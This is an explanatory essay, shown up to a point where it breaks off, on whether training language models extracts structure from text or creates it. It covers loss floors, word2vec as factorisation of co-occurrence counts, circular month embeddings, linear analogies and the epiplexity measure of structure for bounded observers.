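# Does Training a Neural Network on Text Create Structure or Extract It?

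## From random weights to a model of text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Current models are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. After training on a large body of text, or corpus, the same program writes grammatical prose and answers questions, and researchers who look inside it find a good deal of order. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, mentions two known cases: models represent the days of the week on a circle and calendar years along a helix.

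No engineer put the circle there. Perhaps it was already in the text, in the way people write about Mondays and Tuesdays, and training extracted it, or perhaps training created it. People who give opposite answers may mean different things, because "structure" and "create" each have several meanings. Sorting out those meanings requires some knowledge of what happens during training.

### One training step

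A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose design many experiments still copy, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the network stores a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, each embedding has 1,600 numbers. Before training, these numbers are random, so the embedding of "Monday" is no nearer to that of "Tuesday" than to that of "gravel". *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) describes a random start as having no alignment with the truth.

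The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one of the same length, mixing in information from earlier positions. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" in "the river bank" differs from the vector for "bank" in "the savings bank". A "representation" is any vector the network uses to encode a word or a context, at any layer.

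At the end, the network turns the last vector into probabilities. Write f(x) for the vector that the layers produce from the context x, and g(y) for an output vector belonging to the token y. The product f(x)·g(y) is a score for y, and the probability is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training compares this probability with what the text actually contains. If the next token is y, the loss at that position is −ln p(y | x), which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as the probability shrinks. The average over many positions is the cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

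A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens gives each about 0.002 per cent, and its loss is ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. Real networks start close to this point. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) note in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that, with modern weight initialization, an untrained model's predictions are approximately uniform, so its loss per token is about the logarithm of its vocabulary size. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a small model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, for which an even spread gives the maximum uncertainty of 9.01 nats. At the first saved checkpoint, the model's uncertainty was 98.3 per cent of that maximum, and its predictions were practically the same whichever of 71 verbs the sentence contained. Because the starting loss depends on vocabulary size, losses from models with different vocabularies are not directly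 comparable.

Training next calculates how each weight should change, starting at the output. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's predicted probability, with one subtracted if the token is correct; *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) gives the formula. For an untrained GPT-2, the slope is about −0.99998 for the correct token and +0.00002 for each of the others. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the correct token's score and very slightly lowers the other 50,256. Backpropagation carries the calculation back through the layers to the embeddings, and every weight moves a small distance in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

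Training repeats this step many times. The model makes a prediction at every position in each passage, because the correct answers are the same passage shifted by one token, as the code in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the next token, and has no term for grammar, meaning or the order of the weekdays.

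### How low the loss can go

Text is never fully predictable. After "She poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability between them. The uncertainty that remains for such a predictor, averaged over contexts, is the conditional entropy. For contexts of n tokens it is

Hₙ = E[−ln P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)],

where P is the true probability. The expected loss of any model equals this entropy plus a penalty for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, so no model can go below the conditional entropy. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, stress that this floor depends on the data alone, and that it drops as the context gets longer.

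The limit holds for fresh text from the same source. A model can do better on passages it has memorised, so researchers measure loss on text held back from training. No one knows the exact limit for natural language, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, which makes counting impractical. Cagnetta and colleagues approach the limit from above by training models on more and more text and observing where their losses level off.

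Training thus lowers a model's loss from about 10.8 nats towards a minimum set by the text. That minimum limits how good the predictions can be, but it doesn't determine what the network must contain to make them.

### Three places to look for structure

One experiment contains all three things that people call structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language from five hidden random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations has its own token, an integer such as 347 that doesn't indicate which five symbols it stands for.

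The corpus, the process that generated it and the network each have structure. The corpus has measurable regularities, such as how often one integer follows another. The generating process is divided here into five parts, a division that isn't visible in any token. The network's structure is the arrangement of its weights and of the activations they produce. Shai and colleagues calculated that a network tracking the five processes jointly would need representations that vary in 242 dimensions, while one tracking them separately would need only 10. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the integers alone. Its representations shrank to about 10 dimensions, with a separate region for each process.

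In that case the network came to mirror the process that generated its training text, though it had access to that process only through the text. Jerpelea tested whether the same thing happens with text that looks natural. He had a language model write ordinary prose while a hidden variable nudged its choice of words. The variable moved step by step around a ring of eight states. A new network trained on this prose arranged its average representations of the eight states in ring order; of the 2,520 possible orderings, the true one fitted best. A control network, trained on text in which the variable jumped freely among the same states, showed no tendency toward that order. The ring accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation among the eight averages, but the comparison ties it to how the variable moved and not to the states themselves.

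The match is not guaranteed in general, because a network can fail to learn some regularities in the corpus and can have internal order that corresponds to nothing in it. So evidence about one of the three is not necessarily evidence about the others.

### Four meanings of "create"

Someone who denies that training creates anything often has *information about the world* in mind. Here a theorem settles the matter. Let W stand for some facts about the world, X for the corpus and Y for the trained weights, and let I measure how much one thing reveals about another. The data processing inequality, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss at length, then gives

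I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Processing a corpus cannot add information about the world that the text lacks. The random starting weights add none either, because they are independent of the facts. If nothing in the corpus bears on the height of a certain hill, a model trained on it can get the height right only by luck.

The *description length* of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces it. A two-part code describes a data set by first describing a model and then encoding the data with the model's help. The length of the first part measures how much pattern the model holds, and the length of the second measures what is left over as noise. Training creates structure in this sense if the trained model takes more bits to describe than the process that generated the data. File size doesn't measure description length, because a few lines of code and the seed of a random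 number generator can exactly reproduce a freshly initialised network that takes up as much disk space as a trained one.

A third meaning concerns *usability*. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), Larkin and Simon called two representations informationally equivalent if each could be constructed from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, since a peak or a sudden break is obvious only in the graph. A bounded observer, meaning a reader or learner with limited computing time, may be able to get an answer from one form but not from another. Larkin and Simon add that the gain depends on the reader, and that physics students who don't know how to reason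 from diagrams get little out of drawing them.

Finally, training may *choose one encoding* among many that fit equally well. Some of these encodings differ only trivially. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every f(x) by A f(x) and every g(y) by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g(y) leaves the products f(x)·g(y) unchanged, and therefore every prediction too. If two models make exactly the same predictions, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, their embeddings can differ only in this way. But trained models agree only approximately, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximate agreement guarantees much less. It constructs pairs of models whose predictions become as close as one likes while their embeddings remain unrelated by any linear map. It also reports marked differences between the embeddings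 of real image classifiers that performed about equally well. Good prediction alone therefore does not determine the encoding, and something besides the loss has to select it.

### A list of roads and a map

An imaginary small town has nine junctions, A to I, and twelve roads. The town clerk lists the roads one per line, as A–B, B–C, A–D and so on. A draughtsman studies the list, realises that the junctions fit into a three-by-three grid, and draws a map.

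He has extracted an arrangement that the list implied, without creating any information about the town. Anyone could copy the list back from the map, and the map's even spacing is no evidence about distances on the ground, because the list didn't record them.

For a driver who wants to get from A to I, however, the map is new and useful. She can see at a glance that the trip takes four roads, two across and two down. With the list, she would have to look up every road from A, then every road from the junctions those lead to, and keep a record as she went. So drawing the map extracts information from the list and also creates a form that is easier to use.

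The map can take fewer or more bits to describe than the list of roads it came from. The list has twelve lines, each naming two of nine junctions, and takes about 76 bits. Nine positions on a three-by-three grid take about 29, plus a short rule that neighbouring junctions have a road between them. If the draughtsman instead fixes each position to one part in a thousand, he needs about 180 bits, which is more than the list. The choice of encoding is also entirely his, since he could have rotated the map or drawn its mirror image without changing any road.

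In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks only on the individual links of a graph. A lookup table would have been enough to store the links, but the networks developed something like a map, in which the two ends of a long path had similar embeddings although they had never appeared together in training.

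A model's outputs can be a poor guide to the structure inside it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map reconstructed from their outputs bore little resemblance to the real one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined the internals of one of these models, trained on random walks through the streets, and found a faithful map, with a recognisable representation for nearly all of 4,516 intersections. The model's later layers could use this map, and did. When the researchers shifted the model's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, its next move usually completed the trip. The bad routes arose mostly because the model lost track of its position on long, unusual rides.

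### The competing views

Five views of where a trained model's organisation comes from recur in the literature, and some of them are compatible. The first is that training recovers order already in the text, much as word embeddings can be computed by factorising a table of word co-occurrences. The second is that a learner with limited computing time has to build structure that the source lacks. Finzi and colleagues measure the amount of this structure with a quantity called epiplexity. Some researchers think that a randomly initialised network already contains much of what training appears to produce. Others attribute the organisation to gradient descent, which favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In the hierarchical view, text is the product of a tree of hidden choices, which a model uncovers level by level as its data grows. Proponents of this view study the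 process in an artificial language called the random hierarchy model.

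## The view that training recovers order already in the text

Linguists argued over a version of this question long before language models existed. Structural linguists in the United States held that an observer could work out the categories of a language from recorded usage alone. Zellig Harris, their most influential theorist, wrote in *Distributional Structure* (1954) that data are structured with respect to a feature to the extent that one can describe the items and their relations systematically in terms of it. He cared most about distribution, the environments in which a word occurs. "Rice" and "bread" both follow "some" and "a plate of", and neither normally follows "she will", so someone who knew no English could put them in one class. In Harris's sense, structure is a property of the corpus that the observer describes.

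Noam Chomsky broke with the structuralists in the mid-1950s because he thought actual speech was far too noisy for anyone to induce general principles from it. The structuralists also lacked the computers to try. In *Neo-structuralism*, Bensch (1991) argued that Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, was beginning to supply the tool they had lacked.

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used a recurrent network, which receives at each step the current word and its own previous internal state. He trained it to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, run together without breaks, over six passes. Each word was represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, so nothing in the input marked any two words as alike. Elman then averaged the internal state over all occurrences of each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns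 separated from verbs. The verbs divided further by whether they took an object, and the nouns by whether they named something animate. The words that came before "chase", "break" and "smash" formed their own group, which Elman interpreted as large animals. As Bensch points out, these are close to the classes that Harris expected to emerge from counts of which words occur together.

In a later experiment, described in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman moved to sentences with relative clauses nested inside one another. He examined the principal components of the network's internal states, the directions along which those states vary most, and found that they encoded grammatical relations.

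Elman wrote his artificial sentences using the same categories that his network later found. His experiments are a clear case of recovery, because the categories affected word order and the network learned them from it. Using artificial sentences also limits what the experiments can show about English. Bensch warned that a model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar learns that formal system and not the language. Evidence about natural text came two decades later, from a much simpler model.

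### Word vectors from a table of counts

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a program that learns an embedding for every word in a corpus. It is a two-layer network with no nonlinear step between the layers, and it ignores word order. It keeps two vectors for each word, w for the word itself and c for the word as context for another word. Training combines each real pair of neighbouring words with k random pairs, and adjusts the vectors so that w·c is high for the real pair and low for the random ones.

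In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure computes. Suppose that a certain pair occurs n times in the corpus, and that it would occur m times if the same words were scattered at random. Training then presents it n times as a real pair and about km times as a random one. With x = w·c and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the pair contributes

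n ln σ(x) + km ln σ(−x)

to the quantity that training maximises. The slope is zero where nσ(−x) = kmσ(x). Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the best value is

x = ln(n/m) − ln k.

Linguists already knew the term ln(n/m) as pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If the vectors are long enough to fit every pair, training sets each product w·c to the pair's PMI minus a constant. The program is therefore factorising a matrix, which means finding two smaller tables whose product reproduces a large one, and every entry in the large table comes from counting.

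In practice, a vocabulary of many thousands of words has to fit into vectors of only a few hundred dimensions, so some products must miss their targets. Levy and Goldberg showed that training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones, but they didn't show which compromise it reaches. When they factorised a version of the PMI table directly, using 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on word similarity but worse on analogies. So the table alone didn't seem to explain everything the network was doing.

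Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, largely closed that gap. They gave each word a single vector, replaced the word2vec loss with a polynomial that matches it closely when the vectors are small, and weighted all word pairs evenly. With these changes, the loss is, up to constants, the squared distance between the table of products wᵢ·wⱼ and a normalised co-occurrence matrix

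M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. If "ski" and "December" occurred together four times as often as chance predicts, their entry would be (4 − 1)/2.5 = 1.2. An unrelated pair has an entry of 0. The PMI of the first pair is ln 4, or about 1.39, and for weaker associations the two measures are nearly equal. They differ most for pairs that never occur together, whose PMI is minus infinity. In M* the entry is −2, and no entry can fall outside the range from −2 to 2.

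The solution depends on the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that multiplying by the matrix only rescales. The scale factor is called its eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the table. Karkada and colleagues proved that embeddings with d dimensions consist of the d leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The square root appears because a product of two word vectors contains the scale factor twice.

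They also derived how each pattern grows during training. From a small random start, it follows its own S-shaped curve, taking a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²), where λ is its eigenvalue and s² its initial size. With an initial size of one millionth, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 2 takes about 7 units of time, and one with an eigenvalue of 1 takes about 14. This tendency to learn the strongest patterns first is called spectral bias.

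To test their theory against the real word2vec, they trained 200-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. On a standard set of analogies, word2vec scored 68.0 per cent. Embeddings made by factorising M* directly, without training, scored 66.3 per cent, while those made by factorising the PMI matrix scored 8.4 per cent, largely because of word pairs that rarely occur together. The first three components of both the theoretical and the real embeddings corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. By the hundredth component, the words had no obvious theme.

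The view that training recovers existing order is strongest here. Building and factorising the matrix took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, so for this kind of model, training is a slow way to carry out a calculation on counts. The vectors contain no information about the world that the counts lack, but they are more compact, with 200 numbers per word instead of a row of 10,000.

### Why a calendar becomes a circle

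Large models also have more striking geometry than topics, including the circles and curves mentioned at the start. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to a property of the counts called translation symmetry. The names of two months occur together more often than chance by an amount that depends only on the time between the months. April and June therefore have the same value as September and November, because both pairs are two months apart. This makes the months' part of the matrix M* circulant, which means that each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front.

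The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always waves. Suppose that each month, at position x on the calendar, has the value cos(kx). Multiplying by the matrix replaces that value with a weighted sum over all the months. The months at equal distances before and after x have equal weights, so they enter as pairs, and for each pair

cos(k(x + Δ)) + cos(k(x − Δ)) = 2 cos(kΔ) cos(kx).

The right-hand side is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on x, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same holds for sin(kx), with the same multiplier, so sines and cosines come in pairs with equal eigenvalues.

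An imaginary example with four seasons is small enough to work through by hand. The names of adjacent seasons occur together slightly more often than chance, and the names of opposite seasons less often.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

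The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), a cosine sampled at quarter turns, contrasts winter with summer. Multiplied by this pattern, the winter row gives 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, the summer row gives −1.4, and the spring and autumn rows both give 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The result is 1.4 times the original pattern, so the eigenvalue is 1.4. The matching sine, (0, 1, 0, −1), contrasts spring with autumn and has the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 1.0 for the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and 0.2 for the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1).

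A model with only two dimensions keeps the two leading patterns. Scaling each pattern to unit length and multiplying it by the square root of 1.4 puts winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). The seasons are evenly spaced on a circle in calendar order, although no entry in the table specifies a circle or an order.

Of the weaker patterns, the constant one gives every season the same extra coordinate, which moves the circle without changing its shape. The alternating one raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The months in real embeddings have the same saddle shape.

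Besides symmetry, the circle comes first only if words for nearby times occur together more than words for distant ones. A first row of 1.0, −0.2, 0.6, −0.2 also produces a circulant matrix, but its largest eigenvalue, 2.0, belongs to the alternating pattern, so a model would put winter and summer together at one end of a line, and spring and autumn at the other. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia the association between months, and between years, falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time. They proved that in this case the slowest waves always have the largest amplitudes.

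The counts also don't fully determine the embeddings. The original word2vec has two vectors per word, so the invertible maps described earlier can change its embeddings without changing its predictions. Such a map could flatten the circle into an ellipse, though the seasons would keep their order around it. Karkada and colleagues rule out this distortion by assuming a particular random start, in which one set of vectors is a rotated copy of the other. Whether the circle is exactly round therefore depends partly on how training begins.

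### Tests on months, years and places

For their tests, Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences within 16 words across 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They estimated the rate of decay from these counts and used it to predict the shape of the embeddings. They compared the prediction with Wikipedia word embeddings and with the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, Google's two-billion-parameter language model. To get Gemma's representation of a month, they gave it the text "The month of the year is", followed by the month, and recorded the vector at the last token.

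The months formed a circle in both. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a common verb, and the researchers left it out when calculating the principal components.

Years have a beginning and an end, so their matrix doesn't wrap round. The theory therefore predicts waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers, and an open curve instead of a closed loop. The years from 1700 to 2020 followed such a curve in the word embeddings and in Gemma. The word-embedding curve had kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute these to the many Wikipedia articles about those years. The kinks are good evidence for their account, because the geometry is irregular at the same place as the text.

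For places, the researchers used the 48 contiguous US states and assumed that co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The leading patterns varied gradually from one side of the country to the other, and the researchers found similar patterns in word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma. This comparison is looser than the others because the states don't lie on a regular grid, so the researchers had to calculate the patterns numerically, and because they chose the two parameters of their co-occurrence model by eye.

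The theory also explains the surprising finding that a simple weighted sum of a representation's coordinates is often enough to recover a date or a location. A straight line can be approximated by adding up waves, starting with the slowest, and the leading components contain those slow waves. For dates, the theory predicts a squared error that shrinks in proportion to the number of components used. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this rate on the training examples, using embeddings of years from 1900 to 2020. The counts already contained the order of the years, but the embeddings make it easier to use because one weighted sum recovers the date.

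Some of the order in Gemma had nothing to do with the meaning of the words. Gemma's tokeniser splits years into separate digits, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar representations. For the states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest, and the researchers discarded it before the comparison. The theory also tends to miss the absolute size of the waves, though it predicts their frequencies and relative sizes well. Its simplest version assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text about half are negative.

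### Removing the evidence that months occur together

If the circle comes from how often months occur together, it should disappear when that evidence is removed. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the co-occurrence frequency of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which made all the entries among the months zero. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix, not the text. The other entries stayed the same, so a sentence about skiing from December to March would still have linked "skiing" to both months.

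They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the products between their vectors closely matched the associations between months that the researchers had erased.

The explanation is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences which words appear. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

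P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K is the average over the year of g(u)g(u + tᵢ − tⱼ). The association between two words depends only on the gap between their favourite times. Translation symmetry, which the earlier argument had to assume, now follows from the latent variable, and it extends to every seasonal word in the vocabulary.

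This also explains why the edit did so little damage. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit changed only 144 entries, none by more than 2, and a standard bound limits the resulting shift in any eigenvalue to 24, however large the vocabulary. With enough seasonal words, the edit barely changes the leading patterns.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The researchers built a matrix from the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to zero, and the months returned to their circular order. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the order did not return. They had picked the seasonal words by how closely their embeddings matched the calendar, so the result shows that a few suitable words are enough, not that any few words would be. In a larger comparison,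 adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

The text thus records the order of the months many times, and deleting the most direct record leaves the others. Whether the circle survives also depends on the number of dimensions. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros, and the months would not form a circle. A smaller embedding has too few dimensions to store the 144 exceptions, so it fills in those entries from the broader seasonal pattern. All the information comes from the corpus, but the limit on dimensions helps determine which parts of it appear in the vectors.

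### Analogies from independent attributes

The same reasoning applies to the best-known property of word embeddings, that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". *Analogies Explained* (2019) derived this property from co-occurrence counts, with explicit error terms. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) also explains how many dimensions the effect requires and why it is so robust.

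They describe each word by a list of attributes with values of +1 or −1, such as royal or not and male or female. Each attribute affects the word's company independently. In the simplest case, a shared value of attribute k multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + sₖ, and opposite values multiply it by 1 − sₖ, where sₖ is the attribute's strength. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that

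PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ γₖ aᵢₖ aⱼₖ,

where aᵢₖ is the value of attribute k for word i, and γₖ is a positive number that depends on sₖ. Apart from the constant, this is a product of two attribute lists, with each attribute stretched by the square root of γₖ. The embedding of a word is then simply its list of attributes, rescaled. With royalty first and maleness second, "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (−1, 1) and "woman" is (−1, −1). King minus man plus woman is (1, −1), which is "queen".

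The logarithm is essential because without it the matrix has further patterns, made by multiplying attributes together, that don't follow the same arithmetic. The product of royalty and maleness is 1 for "king", −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", so the analogy gives 3 for "queen", but the true value is −1. Korchinski and colleagues therefore expected analogies based on the raw ratios to get worse as added dimensions brought in these patterns, and analogies based on logarithms to stay accurate. They tested this with embeddings from Wikipedia and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. The logarithmic version was more accurate, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimension.

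In their model, 12 attributes give 4,096 possible words, and analogies still worked when the researchers kept only 15 per cent of those words and added noise to the counts. In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported that analogies survive the removal of every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski and colleagues saw little loss on Wikipedia when they set the corresponding matrix entries to zero. As with the months, the direct entries are a small part of the evidence, because maleness affects how "king" occurs with thousands of words besides "queen".

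Real vocabularies do not fit this model exactly. A word such as "bank" has several meanings, and so several lists of attributes. The model also treats all attributes as independent, but some depend on others. For example, only animals can be mammals.

### From word pairs to whole contexts

All of these theorems concern models that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from pairs of words, whereas the vectors in a large language model depend on context. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same pairs of words within the same window, so any theory based on counts of these pairs treats them alike.

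Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory comes from word embeddings, but they point out that the shapes it predicts also appear in Gemma. They also cite research indicating that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before complicated ones, which suggests that a model builds its handling of context on top of pairwise statistics. Low-order statistics also predict how fast a model's loss falls with more data.

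The evidence from Gemma supports this reply for individual concepts. The prompts were the same except for the month, year or state at the end, so the experiments measured how a model arranges a set of names in a fixed context. They did not test whether different sentences with similar meanings have similar representations, or whether co-occurrence could predict that similarity.

One result in the same paper shows a limit of the theory. When Gemma received the word "May" alone, its representation didn't fit the circle formed by the other months, and this distortion persisted through every layer. When the sentence made clear that "May" was a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer and the circle became more regular. Word embeddings can't make this correction because they have one vector for both uses of "May". The circle may come from pairwise counts, but the model uses context to compute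 which words belong on it.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds the same kind of table for contexts, with a row for each context and a column for each possible next token. It finds that concepts again correspond to the principal components of the training statistics. The analysis assumes that training can set each context's vector directly and independently, but a real transformer computes these vectors from the tokens, using the same weights for every context. The paper's exact solution for the course of training also requires a squared loss, whereas language models train on cross-entropy.

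Counting also works poorly for long contexts. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million ordered pairs, and a corpus of a few billion tokens can give useful estimates for many of them. But there are about 10⁴⁴ possible ten-word contexts. Almost every long context in a corpus occurs only once, so its row in the table contains a single observed next token. Two such rows rarely have enough in common to show that the contexts mean similar things. The network has to get that similarity from something else, such as the words the contexts share, the way its layers combine them, or a bias of gradient descent, which can favour a particular geometry even when the training signal doesn't require it.

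Defenders of the view can reply that training recovers regularities of the corpus in general, and that word pairs are only the easiest ones to count. The five-process experiment by Shai and colleagues fits this broader version, because the network recovered hidden parts of the generating process that no single token revealed. But the broader version loses much of what made the narrow one convincing. Researchers could name the table behind word embeddings, factorise it without a network and get nearly the same vectors, whereas the only known way to obtain a large model's representations of whole contexts is to train a network.

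## The view that computation creates structure the source lacks

If no one can get a large model's representations without training a network, training seems to create something new. There are two standard arguments against that conclusion.

One is the data processing inequality, which rules out any gain in information about the world. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof for machine learning. Let W again stand for facts about the world, X for the corpus and Y for the trained weights. What X and Y together reveal about W can be split in two ways:

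I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y),

where the bar means "given". Given the corpus, the weights depend only on the training procedure and on random numbers that have nothing to do with W, so the second term on the left is zero. No term can be negative, so I(W; Y) cannot exceed I(W; X). Other measures of information obey similar limits. A fixed function cannot raise the Shannon entropy of its input, which is the uncertainty about it in bits. It also adds at most about its own length to the description length of the data, also known as their Kolmogorov complexity.

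The other argument is that a model's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities equal those of the source, so the source is a perfect model of itself and a trained network can at best copy it. If a ten-line program wrote the corpus, the ideal model would also be about ten lines long.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess without any human games, from rules that fit into a few hundred bytes. It ended with a network of tens of millions of parameters that played better than any person. Both arguments lead to the odd conclusion that it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues published an answer to them in January 2026. They accept the mathematics but reject the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing time.

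### Separating structure from noise

Their definition builds on the two-part code, a model followed by the data encoded with its help. The model is a program P, and it has to work within a time limit T, both when it calculates the probability of some data and when it produces samples. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimises the total length

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected length of the encoded data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term, evaluated for P*, is their time-bounded entropy.

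A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that treats every outcome as equally likely predicts them as well as any other program. Their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. The sequence 010101… has little of either. Epiplexity is high only if a long program saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds in length. A routine that takes 1,000 bits to write down and saves a hundredth of a bit per token does so only after 100,000 tokens, which is why larger data sets usually have more epiplexity.

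The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, the functions that computers use to produce apparently random numbers. Such a function stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast test can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c, and epiplexity ≤ c + nε,

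where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast test may still have. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million, the Shannon entropy is 256 bits, since the seed determines everything. To the bounded observer, the output contains about a million bits of noise.

The proof uses a good predictor as a test for telling the generator's outputs from coin flips. Probabilities sum to 1, so a program can give a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more to at most 2^(n−t) strings. A string of n coin flips is one of these with a chance of at most 2^−t. If a fast program gave the generator's outputs probabilities that high more often than that, checking its probabilities would distinguish them from coin flips, which by definition no fast test can do. The possible savings, added up over all values of t, come to only a bit or two, plus the nε term.

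A deterministic computation can therefore greatly increase the information that a bounded observer measures in data. But the increase here is all noise, and the epiplexity stays nearly constant. Finzi and colleagues rely mainly on experiments to address whether computation can also create structure.

### Reading structure off a loss curve

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They describe a network's training run instead of its weights, because the file size of the weights would overstate what the network has learned.

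In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's current probabilities, and the length of the code equals the network's loss on that batch, measured in bits. Both then train their copies on the batch, which keeps the copies identical, and go on to the next.

Suppose that four batches take 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits to send. After receiving these 24 bits, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. With the final network, each batch would have taken only 4 bits, for a total of 16. The difference of 8 bits is the estimate of how much the network absorbed, and it equals the area between the loss curve and its final level. Random data would take 10 bits per batch throughout, so the area would be zero. With very simple data, the loss would drop quickly and then stay flat, so the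 area would be small.

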